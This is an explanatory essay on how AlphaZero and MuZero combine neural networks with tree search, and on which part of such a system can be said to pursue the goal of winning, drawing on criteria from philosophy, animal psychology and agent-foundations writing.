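# Where goal-directedness resides in AlphaZero, MuZero and other game systems that combine search with neural networks

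## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a level no human can match. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, published it in December 2017. MuZero followed two years later. It reaches the same level without a copy of the rules and also plays Atari video games. Both programs choose moves by combining a neural network with a tree search. The network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers ("weights") set by training. It takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The tree search is hand-written code that works through possible continuations and uses the network's outputs to compare them.

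AlphaZero's network and search do quite different jobs, so although it is natural to say that the program is trying to win, it is much less obvious what inside it "trying" refers to.

The design grew out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had a network that proposed moves, a second network that judged positions, and a search that used both. But its training began with the moves of human experts, and its search relied partly on rollouts, quick games that a simpler move-picker played to the end to see who won. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or rollouts and merged the two networks into one. AlphaGo Zero won by 100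 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

AlphaZero uses the same method without the parts that suit only Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go with nearly identical settings. They reported the final results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a conventional champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

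### The network

AlphaZero's network computes a single function, (p, v) = f(s). The input s describes the position. In chess it is a stack of eight-by-eight grids that record where the pieces stand now and in the previous seven positions, along with castling rights, repetitions and similar details. A long series of shared layers processes this input before the network splits into two short branches, or "heads".

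The policy head produces p, a list of probabilities with one entry for each move. In chess, the list has 4,672 entries, enough for every way a piece could travel from any square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head produces v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. A value of 0.3 could mean a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing.

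Writers on these systems usually speak of a "policy network" and a "value network", but in AlphaZero these are two outputs of one network. When Silver and colleagues compared designs for AlphaGo Zero, a combined network predicted expert moves slightly less accurately than two separate networks, but it evaluated positions more accurately and raised the program's playing strength by around 600 Elo. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.) They attributed the gain partly to faster computation, but more to the double task, which pushes the network towards a representation of the board that serves both purposes.

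A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A program could run a single forward pass and play the move with the highest probability. This player is called the raw network. The full player, which beat Stockfish, runs the network many times for each move because the search calls it at every new position it reaches.

### One simulation, step by step

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. The name is a leftover from older programs that judged positions by random play, which AlphaZero does not use. The search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board. Each branch is a move, and each point where branches meet is the position that the moves leading to it would produce. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program keeps these numbers:

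- N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone through that move;
- Q(s,a), the average of all the evaluations the search has collected beyond that move;
- P(s,a), the prior, which is the probability the policy head gave the move before any search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that "prior" does not have its usual statistical sense here.

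The tree grows by repeated simulations, 800 for each move during AlphaZero's training. A simulation has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program scores every legal move with a formula that combines Q, P and N, and follows the move with the highest score. It does the same in the position that results, and so on down the tree, until it arrives at a leaf, a position at the edge where the search has not yet been.
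2. **Expansion.** The program adds the leaf to the tree, along with its legal moves. Each new move begins with no visits.
3. **Evaluation.** A forward pass on the leaf yields priors for the new moves and a value v for the position. If the leaf is a terminal position, one in which the game is over, the program takes the result from the rules instead.
4. **Backup.** The program carries the value back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average Q absorbs the new number.

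In a two-player game, a position that is good for White is equally bad for Black, so the backup has to flip the value's sign at each turn on the way up the tree. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes this step for a recent system based on AlphaZero's design. Selection then uses the same formula on both players' turns, with Q always measured for the player to move. As a result, the simulated opponent also plays strong replies, as rated by the same network.

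Braun also gives an example of the effect, in which the policy head puts its highest probability on a move that wins a pawn. Early simulations follow that move, and some reach a dangerous reply. The low values from those lines reduce the move's average, so later simulations shift towards a safer alternative.

Conventional chess engines compute a minimax value, which assumes that each side always plays its best move, so the root takes its value from a single leaf. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations in a subtree. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas minimax would pass the largest error up to the root. With unlimited simulations, visits concentrate on the best replies and the average approaches the minimax value.

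### The selection rule

The formula in the selection step decides where the search spends its effort. The AlphaZero preprint describes it only in words, but Silver and colleagues print it in full for AlphaGo Zero. At each position s the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a), P(s,a) and N(s,a) are the move's average value, prior and visit count. The sum Σ N(s,b) is the total visit count of all legal moves b in the position. The programmers choose the constant c, which sets the weight of the second half of the formula relative to the first.

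Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as the move gets more visits.

Suppose c = 1.5 and the search has made 12 visits from a position, ten to move A and two to move B. Four other moves, which the search has not tried, share the remaining prior probability at 0.05 each. The square root of 12 is about 3.46.

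| Move | P | Q | N | Exploration bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.7 × 3.46 / 11 ≈ 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.46 / 3 ≈ 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Each other move | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 3.46 / 1 ≈ 0.26 | 0.26 |

The next simulation goes through B, although the prior for A is seven times as high. A still has the bigger bonus, even after five times as many visits, but B's higher average more than makes up the difference.

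If the new leaf beyond B gets a value of 0.3, B's average stays the same but its bonus drops, and A moves narrowly ahead again, 0.444 to 0.435. If the leaf gets −0.6 because the opponent has a strong reply, B's average falls to 0 and its score to about 0.14. The search would then not visit B again for some time.

Over a longer search, the averages matter more than the priors. If A and B kept the averages in the table and the four other moves averaged 0, B would have roughly 630 of the first 800 visits, despite its prior of 0.1. Its bonus would be below 0.01, and its lead over A would come almost entirely from Q.

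Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that if every move had the same average value, the visits would be roughly proportional to the priors. The search would then use a lot of computation to reproduce the policy head's own distribution. Any large, lasting departure from that distribution must therefore come from differences in the evaluations.

Systems of this type all weigh a move's average value against its prior, but they differ in details such as the value they give an untried move. AlphaGo Zero gives it a Q of 0, as in the table, while Braun starts it somewhat below the average value of the position it is played from. The difference matters when a player is losing, because if every move examined so far averages −0.5, a default of 0 makes each untried move look attractive.

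### From visit counts to a move, and back into the network

When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero picks its move based on how many times the search visited each move from the root. In a match it plays the most-visited move. During training it picks at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts, so that its games vary.

The program plays the move with the most visits, which is not always the one with the highest average. If the search above had stopped at 12 visits, the program would have played A, with ten visits, despite B's better average. B's average would have rested on only two evaluations, and a move collects many visits only if its average holds up under repeated evaluation. Silver and colleagues illustrate the process with a position from one of the games against Stockfish, showing the tree at stages from 100 simulations to a million. The search explores pushing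 a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushes one to d5.

The visit counts have a second use, in training. AlphaZero starts from random weights and with no human games. It plays against itself, running a full search for every move on both sides, and stores each position along with the share of visits each move received (call it π) and the final result of the game (z, which is −1, 0 or +1). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce

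(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term is smallest when the value head's estimate v matches the result of the game. The other term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities p match the visit shares π. In the 800-visit version of the example, training would push the policy head's figure for B up from 0.1 towards 0.79. In effect, then, the policy head learns to anticipate the search that it guides.

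One training target, the visit shares, comes from the search, which produces a new set for every position searched. The other, the game result, comes from the rules. A single result is used to label every position in a game, so this target is rather noisy. Wu treats the shortage of game results as a main bottleneck in training.

The adjusted network goes back into self-play, where its better priors and values make the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, place AlphaZero in a large family of algorithms that alternate between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using the estimates to improve it. During self-play, the program mixes noise into the priors at the root so that even moves with a tiny prior get an occasional visit, which keeps the loop from settling too early. The chess version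 trained for about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the position and the tree change from move to move during a match.

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero learns how to play well, but its programmers supply the rules. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game has ended. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the search tree with three learned functions.

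- The **representation function** turns the observations so far (board positions, or frames of a video game) into a hidden state, a block of numbers that serves as the root of the tree.
- The **dynamics function** takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward.
- The **prediction function** takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, much as AlphaZero's two heads do for a board position.

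A simulation follows the same steps as before, except that the program extends the tree by applying the dynamics function to a hidden state instead of making a move on a simulated board. The selection rule is also almost the same, but MuZero replaces the constant c with a factor that starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. For video games, where points are earned during play and scores have no fixed range, the backup also adds up the predicted rewards along the path, and the program rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1.

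At the root of the search, MuZero can still use the game's rules to check which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree, it does not filter out illegal moves and relies on the policy output, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the training games. AlphaZero stops searching a line at checkmate and uses the actual result, but MuZero uses the network's value there as it does everywhere else. Its search can even continue past the end of the game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same outcome.

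MuZero trains on short stretches of stored games. The program encodes a position, feeds the next five moves played through the dynamics function one at a time, and compares its predictions at each step with what the search and the game had produced. The error covers rewards, values and move probabilities but not the board, so nothing requires a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the position, or to correspond to a legal position at all. Hamrick and colleagues added such a requirement and found that the model became slightly more accurate, while MuZero's behaviour stayed much the same.

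MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that with ten seconds a move in Go, against roughly a tenth of a second in training, MuZero's learned model still let it play as well as AlphaZero with its perfect simulator. In AlphaZero's search, judgements came from the network and facts about the game came from hand-written rules. MuZero's network also produces the positions that the search compares, which makes this fairly clear division less clear and complicates the question of where the goal lies.

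### Leela Chess Zero and KataGo

Much of the evidence about how these systems work comes from two related open-source systems, whose code and trained networks anyone can download and examine. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine based on AlphaZero's published design. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, launched it with others in January 2018. Volunteers run its self-play games on their computers.

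David Wu developed KataGo, a Go program, while at the trading firm Jane Street. It uses the selection rule above with c = 1.1, and its first main run overtook a strong Facebook replication of AlphaZero after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Much of the reduction in computation came from training the network to predict extra things, such as the final score and which player will own each point of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how such programs can lose, targeted KataGo because it was then the strongest publicly available Go system. According to the study, KataGo's policy head learns to mimic the search and its value head learns to predict the winner, as in AlphaZero.

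### The question

When a trained system of this kind plays a game, which part of it pursues the goal of winning? This question is separate from whether the training process is an agent. One answer is the search, since it compares possible futures and chooses a move. Another is the network, which supplies every prior and nearly every evaluation and can play without search. A third is that only the full player, search and network together, has the goal. It may also be wrong to look for the goal in any single part, or the answer may depend on what "goal-directed" means.

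## What it means to call a system, or part of one, goal-directed

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produced AlphaZero, researchers call almost any trained system an "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2023) argues that this label is very little evidence that a trained network has goals. Researchers were already using the word in 1995, before deep learning, and they did not choose it on evidence about how trained networks work. Turner likens the usage to a detective who picks a suspect at random and starts calling that person "the criminal". The neutral word is "policy", which means a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Some policies may well plan. Turner imagines a network that searches three steps ahead for the action leading to the most diamonds, and would call that computation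 agentic, but only after someone had discovered that the network works that way.

What would count as finding out depends on what a goal is. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, list seven existing characterisations of agents before they add their own. For game programs, five criteria cover most of the ground:

- **Interpretation.** A system has a goal if assuming that it has one predicts its behaviour well.
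- **Mechanism.** A system has a goal if it models its environment, uses the model to plan towards a goal that it represents, and carries out the plans.
- **Robustness.** A system has a goal if it reaches that goal in many different environments.
- **Devaluation.** An action is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses its value. If it does not change, it is a habit.
- **Causal adaptation.** A system is an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects.

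### Interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the everyday practice of predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. One of his regular examples was a chess computer. Someone could predict its every move by following the code, but a human opponent has no time for that and does much better to assume that the computer wants to win and will find good moves. In Dennett's view, whether it really wants to win depends only on how reliably such predictions work.

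Dennett also described a chess-program designer who complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works out what might be going on inside such a program. It could contain a plain instruction to deploy the queen early. It would then execute the instruction without representing it anywhere, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it stretches when pulled. Or it could consider its pieces in order of value, cheapest first, and move on to the next piece only when no move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the program will reach the queen too soon. It is also possible that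 nothing in the program concerns the queen at all. Suppose it has some weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only a queen move will protect its knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, the goal is the opponent's. (Cummins sets aside as boring the case where the program writes "deploy the queen" into its memory during play.)

The designer's remark would be equally useful about all of these programs. The interpretation criterion is therefore easy to apply to a whole machine, but it does little to show where inside the machine a goal might be.

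It also risks being too broad, since any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, narrows it by calling a system goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in situations new to it by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shah excludes goals like "follow this particular policy", but says he has no theory of which goals to exclude. Orseau and colleagues instead treat a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that when a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, there is nothing to shorten. They add that a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent whose objective is to reduce the flow of water.

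### Mechanism and robustness

A published reply to Turner's essay gives two definitions of an agent, one based on how a system works internally and one based on its performance. Under the first, the mechanism criterion, an agent learns a model of its environment, uses the model to generate plans towards a particular goal, and executes them.

Read strictly, the word "learns" would separate MuZero, which learns its model, from AlphaZero. The difference seems to matter little, because a program that plans with a ready-made model is still planning. The goal is the harder part. If the system has to represent its goal, in Cummins's sense of the word, then an instruction it merely executes does not count. Code that always picks the highest number may in effect aim at winning if the numbers are chances of winning, but the aim is then partly in the code and partly in whatever produces the numbers.

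The robustness criterion defines goal-directedness by performance. An agent must pursue its goal effectively in an unknown environment, so it has to do well in a wide variety of environments. The reply notes that a trained policy may fail this criterion, since it can become useless outside its training environment.

Whether a board-game system counts as goal-directed depends heavily on what counts as a different environment. A new opponent or an odd starting position is a mild change. AlphaZero handles many changes of this kind, since most of the positions in any long game are new to it. Changing how the knight moves is a much more severe test. A system might fail that test after passing the milder ones, and the failure would not necessarily show that it had never been trying to win.

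In a related proposal, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. A board with AlphaZero playing one side fits this definition well, because from nearly any reasonable start it ends up in positions that AlphaZero has won. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't specify which part of the optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment, and this is what is disputed about AlphaZero.

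Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show mathematically that a decision-maker who keeps choosing well as the environment shifts must have learned something about what causes what. In their example, a doctor treats patients whose diseases an outside observer cannot see. The observer changes the population, for instance by curing everyone of one disease, and watches how the doctor's treatment policy adapts. From enough such changes, the observer can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other. In tests on randomly generated cases, Richens and Everitt could recover the causal structure with high accuracy even from decision-makers who were often some way short of optimal.

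So a very robust system has the model that the mechanism criterion requires, at least in the sense that someone could extract it from the system's choices. But the system need not plan, because the result applies to any policy that adapts in the right way, whether it reasons at the moment of choice or uses answers prepared in advance. For these tests, Richens and Everitt simulated decision-makers by calculating the best policy in each environment and then adding some errors.

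### Devaluation: goal-directed actions and habits

Animal psychologists have a laboratory test for goals. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, describes an early version by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the animals developed an aversion to the reward. Finally, the animals could press the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

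Withholding the reward stops the animals from discovering at the lever that pressing now brings something nasty. If they press less, they must be combining two things they learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that the food is now bad. Animals with only moderate training did press less. Psychologists call the action a habit if an animal presses as much as before, which they expect after very long training. The situation triggers a habit regardless of what the action leads to.

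*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test, contingency degradation, which Balleine and Dickinson used alongside devaluation. The food keeps its value, but the experimenters deliver it whether or not the animal presses. Pressing declines here too, so the animal has been tracking whether pressing affects the delivery of food. In this tradition, a goal-directed action therefore depends on knowing what the action leads to and what that outcome is worth.

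A goal-directed animal can act on outdated knowledge of what an outcome is worth. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine argue that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state, such as hunger, by experiencing the outcome in that state. Until then, the animal could keep working for something it would no longer enjoy and still be pursuing a goal.

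Experiments on people have run into a similar difficulty. In several studies, participants ate a food until they were supposedly sick of it, yet most of them kept pressing the key that earned it. Some researchers concluded that habits can form in a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued an outcome that had earned money by making it lose money. Most of the students adjusted, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and the team found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. Anyone who tried the test on AlphaZero would also need to check that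 winning had lost its value for the part being tested.

Machine learning has a similar-looking distinction between model-free and model-based systems. A model-free system stores the results of experience as a policy or as a value for each action, and chooses directly from these. A model-based system also has a model of what its actions lead to, which it can use to choose. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, draws on Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which compares model-free learning to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour. The textbook gives the example of a rat in a maze. A rat that knows the layout can change its route as soon as it finds out that a reward has changed, while a rat with only stored values for each turn has to relearn them. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes the corresponding theory of the brain, in which one system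 retrieves values from memory and another uses a model of the world.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects to equating model-free learning with habits, because model-free learning is driven entirely by the value of outcomes, whereas habits no longer depend on them. The objection also counts against calling AlphaZero's search its goal-directed half and its network its habits. Shah, replying to Shimi, went further and used AlphaZero without its tree search as a counterexample. Shah wrote that it is model-free and yet still seems fairly goal-directed. Shah thought the same, to a lesser degree, of a hard-coded robot that has no model of anything and gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall.

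Much of this disagreement is about the criterion. Shah has in mind how well a system does across many situations, while the textbook comparison concerns what happens when the value of an outcome changes. Even an animal's habit eventually fades if it keeps producing bad results, but the raw network's weights do not change during play, so nothing that happens in a match can alter its responses in later games.

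### Causal adaptation

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

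0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so treacherous that the mouse slips three times out of four.

The same method can distinguish a system's goals from its means. If being in the right square no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Its response to changes in the cheese does not depend on any further consequence in the model, which marks the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn this method into an algorithm and prove that it identifies agents correctly under certain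 assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to a change, which no real chess player does.

Contingency degradation is very close to this criterion because it changes an action's effects. Devaluation changes only how much those effects are worth, and Kenton and colleagues would treat that as a change to the variable that represents the goal.

To count as an agent, a system must have some way of learning that its actions now have different effects. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. If its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced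 a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, "in general, won't be an agent".

The words "in general" allow for exceptions. A system with frozen weights can still take in new information about what its actions do. AlphaZero's weights are fixed during a match, but its search uses the rules of the game again for every position it adds to the tree.

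### Two players with identical moves

Shah's essay has a good test case for what it means to call a system goal-directed. Two programs play perfect tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax to search every possible continuation, and the other looks up the position in a table that lists the same moves, so no opponent could tell them apart by their moves.

Then the rules change so that three in a row loses, which amounts to devaluing the outcome. The minimax program plays the new game perfectly, while the table keeps producing moves that were good in the old one. A causal version of the test would make every mark land in the mirror-image square. The minimax program could again adjust if it had access to the new rule, but the table could not.

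Search alone does not make a program adapt. The search also needs an up-to-date way of telling a win from a loss, which can come from elsewhere. Shah's minimax program checks the current rules before it moves. If its programmer had written the old winning condition into the code, it would search just as thoroughly, then line up three in a row and lose. Shah regards search as neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directed behaviour. A program could search through its options for one that starts with the letter A. Humans often pursue goals without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions.

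The mechanism criterion distinguishes the two players even under the ordinary rules, because only one of them plans. The robustness criterion distinguishes them only if the reversed game counts as one of the environments. The interpretation criterion in its plain form does not distinguish them, and some writers accept this. *Three Levels of Motivation*, an online essay, argues that a hard-coded tic-tac-toe player with good enough results is still best described as optimising for tic-tac-toe.

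The table player can pass Shah's test without planning if it has a second table for the reversed game and a switch to select between the two. A third table would let it pass a similar test using the mirror-image game. With enough tables, it could pass any finite list of behavioural tests this way.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) bases a famous argument about intelligence on a machine like this. The machine takes Alan Turing's test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell machine from human. In Block's example, a huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one side talks sense, perhaps by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins that way and types the next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block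 says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes the intelligence it displays to the programmers.

Block also describes a man called Jones who appears to be a genius because he plays two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. One objection is that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any machine would belong to whoever programmed it. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, but if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, some particular programmer thought of that pun and put it in.

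Block's argument applies fairly well to goals, though he does not discuss them. A system might do everything a goal-directed player would do because it stores results from a player that really was goal-directed. This possibility is a good reason to look at mechanisms as well as behaviour, and an obvious worry about a policy head trained to match the results of a search.

AlphaZero's network must have learned something more general than a table of positions and moves. A complete table is easy to make for tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand positions, but chess has something like 10^44, and a network with millions of weights cannot store an entry for each. The network therefore has to produce sensible moves in positions that never came up in training. Only evidence about the network can show whether what it learned includes planning or a represented goal.

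### Being bad at reaching a goal

Shimi argues in *Focus* (2020) that a system can be trying to win even if it consistently loses, using DeepMind's programs as an example. AlphaGo will consistently lose to AlphaZero, but it would be strange to say that it has stopped trying to win. Weak human players try to win too. Shimi allows that there may be some minimum level of skill, since a player can be so bad that it becomes debatable what it is trying to do.

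Shimi's proposed measure, "focus", starts with a set of goal states, which for Go could be all the finished games that the program has won. Those states get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The system's focus on the goal is high if its policy is close to any policy that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including a half-trained one. Two policies are close if, for instance, they choose the same action in nearly every state. A mediocre Go program can have a high score because it plays like a half-trained learner.

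Shimi acknowledges that the details are difficult. If no training counts as a small amount of training, every policy is on the list and every system is fully focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update every state, but a reply pointed out that a program that had visited every state in Go would be extremely capable, so the measure would again depend on competence. Another problem is that a robot focused on fetching bananas would also count as fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". The suggested fix was to measure focus over many environments, including some without bananas, which brings the measure much closer to the robustness criterion.

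A reply by the researcher xuan is more directly useful for AlphaZero. It considers planners with a limited search budget, and separates how well their search is guided from how much they search. A planner with excellent guidance may need very little search to succeed, and a long search may make up for poor guidance. In AlphaZero, the network provides the guidance and the number of simulations is the budget.

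Playing strength is weak evidence of whether a system has the goal of winning. The raw network could have that goal even if it is several hundred Elo weaker than the full player, and a lookup table can play perfect tic-tac-toe without having that goal.

### Applying the criteria to parts

The people who devised these criteria mostly had whole animals or whole programs in mind. To apply them to a part of AlphaZero, we have to decide what counts as that part's action and what counts as its surroundings. The raw network's preferred move is the natural choice for its action. The search's action is the move it finally selects, and its surroundings include the network, which supplies suggested moves and evaluations. Kenton and colleagues note that an advanced system can be goal-directed as a whole even if none of its several components is an agent, so the full player needs its own column.

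| Criterion | The search | The raw network | The full player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretation | Assuming that it aims to win predicts which move it selects | Assuming that it aims to win predicts its preferred move, even in unfamiliar positions | Assuming that it aims to win predicts the move it plays, even in unfamiliar positions |
| Mechanism | The search itself represents the goal and plans towards it, even if the model and evaluations come from elsewhere | A single forward pass involves a model of the game, a represented goal and planning towards it | The model, the represented goal and the planning exist somewhere in the system and together determine the move |
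| Robustness | It finds winning moves with different networks, opponents and perhaps rules | Its preferred moves win against varied opponents, from unusual positions and perhaps under changed rules | The moves it plays win under the same range of conditions |
| Devaluation | With the network unchanged, it selects a different move when winning loses its value | With its weights unchanged, it prefers a different move when winning loses its value | With the weights unchanged, it plays a different move when winning loses its value |
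| Causal adaptation | With the network unchanged, it selects a different move when moves have new effects and it has access to them | With its weights unchanged, it prefers a different move when its input conveys the new effects | With the weights unchanged, it plays a different move when any part of the system has access to the new effects |

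## Where the goal of winning enters the calculation

To run a devaluation test on AlphaZero, an experimenter would have to remove the value of winning, which requires finding the parts of the program that assign it. Some are hand-written code and others are in the network's weights.

### AlphaZero: rules, backup and value head

The goal of winning enters the calculation most directly through the scoring of terminal positions, where the result comes from the rules of the game, not the network. Silver and colleagues list this scoring among the few pieces of game knowledge they built into AlphaZero.

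The scale for scoring results is a design choice. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, and Silver and colleagues replaced this with the expected result so that AlphaZero could take account of draws. Neither version rewards winning quickly or by a large margin. Go programs of this type often play slack moves when ahead and win by a small margin. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) has a similar example from a version of chess in which stalemate counts as a win. AlphaZero takes a slow route to checkmate in one game, and the commentary points out that its training scores only the end result. So "the goal of winning" is shorthand for getting the highest expected score when only the final result counts.

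A second source is the backup, which combines the rules' results with the network's estimates in a single average and contains no chess knowledge. If ten simulations pass through a move, and two end in checkmate (+1) while eight stop at leaves worth 0.3, the move's average is 0.44. It is impossible to tell from that number alone how much of it came from the rules. The change of sign at each turn gives the simulated opponent the opposite goal. Because the selection rule favours high averages, the code determines whether the program seeks high or low scores.

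The third source is the value head, and for much of a game it is the only one that supplies scores. A search of 800 simulations from an opening position normally stops far short of checkmate, so nearly every evaluation in the tree is an estimate. An estimate could even end a game, since AlphaZero could resign in its matches against Stockfish when its estimated chance of winning was 5%.

The scoring rule affects play in two ways. It acts directly when a simulation reaches the end of a game, and indirectly through the value head, which learned to predict the results of games scored by that rule. Editing the rule after training changes only the direct effect.

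The policy head, by contrast, outputs move probabilities rather than a score. It learned to predict the search's visit shares, which depended on who was winning, so the goal shaped those probabilities. But a prior of 0.7 contains no term for the result that someone could reverse. Inverting the probabilities would favour all the moves the search had neglected, whatever was wrong with them, so it would not produce a player that is good at losing.

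### MuZero: learned values and a learned model

MuZero's tree has no equivalent of the scoring rule, because the network supplies the value even at checkmate. The design also includes a learned reward, but it has no role in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the reward error out of training for chess, shogi and Go, where nothing before the end of the game earns a reward, so only the value output distinguishes winning from losing. In Atari games, the program learns to predict the points from each action, and its value target is the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after.

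| | AlphaZero | MuZero in board games | MuZero in Atari games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of a game inside the tree | The rules give −1, 0 or +1 | The network gives a value | The network gives a value |
| Rewards along the way | None | None | The network predicts them |
| Leaf estimate | Value head, trained on game results | Value output, trained on game results | Value output, trained on points and later search estimates |
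| Backup | Code averages values and switches sides | Code averages values and switches sides | Code adds predicted rewards to the leaf value and averages |
| Prior | Policy head, trained on visit shares | Policy output, trained on visit shares | Policy output, trained on visit shares |

The goal also affects what MuZero's model of the game contains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model's transitions, its predictions of the next state, have no direct training target. A transition counts as correct if it leads to accurate predictions of policy, value and reward.

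Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. One step of planning updates the number for state s to

T[v](s) = expected value of ( r + γ · v(s′) )

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state when π chooses the action, and γ is a discount on the future (1 in board games). Two models are **value equivalent** for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. They can disagree about everything else.

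Suppose a move leads to position X, but the model's prediction corresponds to a different position, Y. If both are worth 0.4, the update is 0.4 either way and the mistake is harmless. If the goal changes so that X is worth 0 and Y is worth −0.8, the same mistake makes an even position look nearly lost.

How much a model can get wrong depends on how many policies and functions it must produce the right updates for. Grimm and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of dimensions that remain free. For an environment with ten states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 360 free dimensions. Requiring the right updates for four independent policies and five independent functions leaves up to 200. With the same four policies and ten independent functions, none remain, so only the true transitions qualify.

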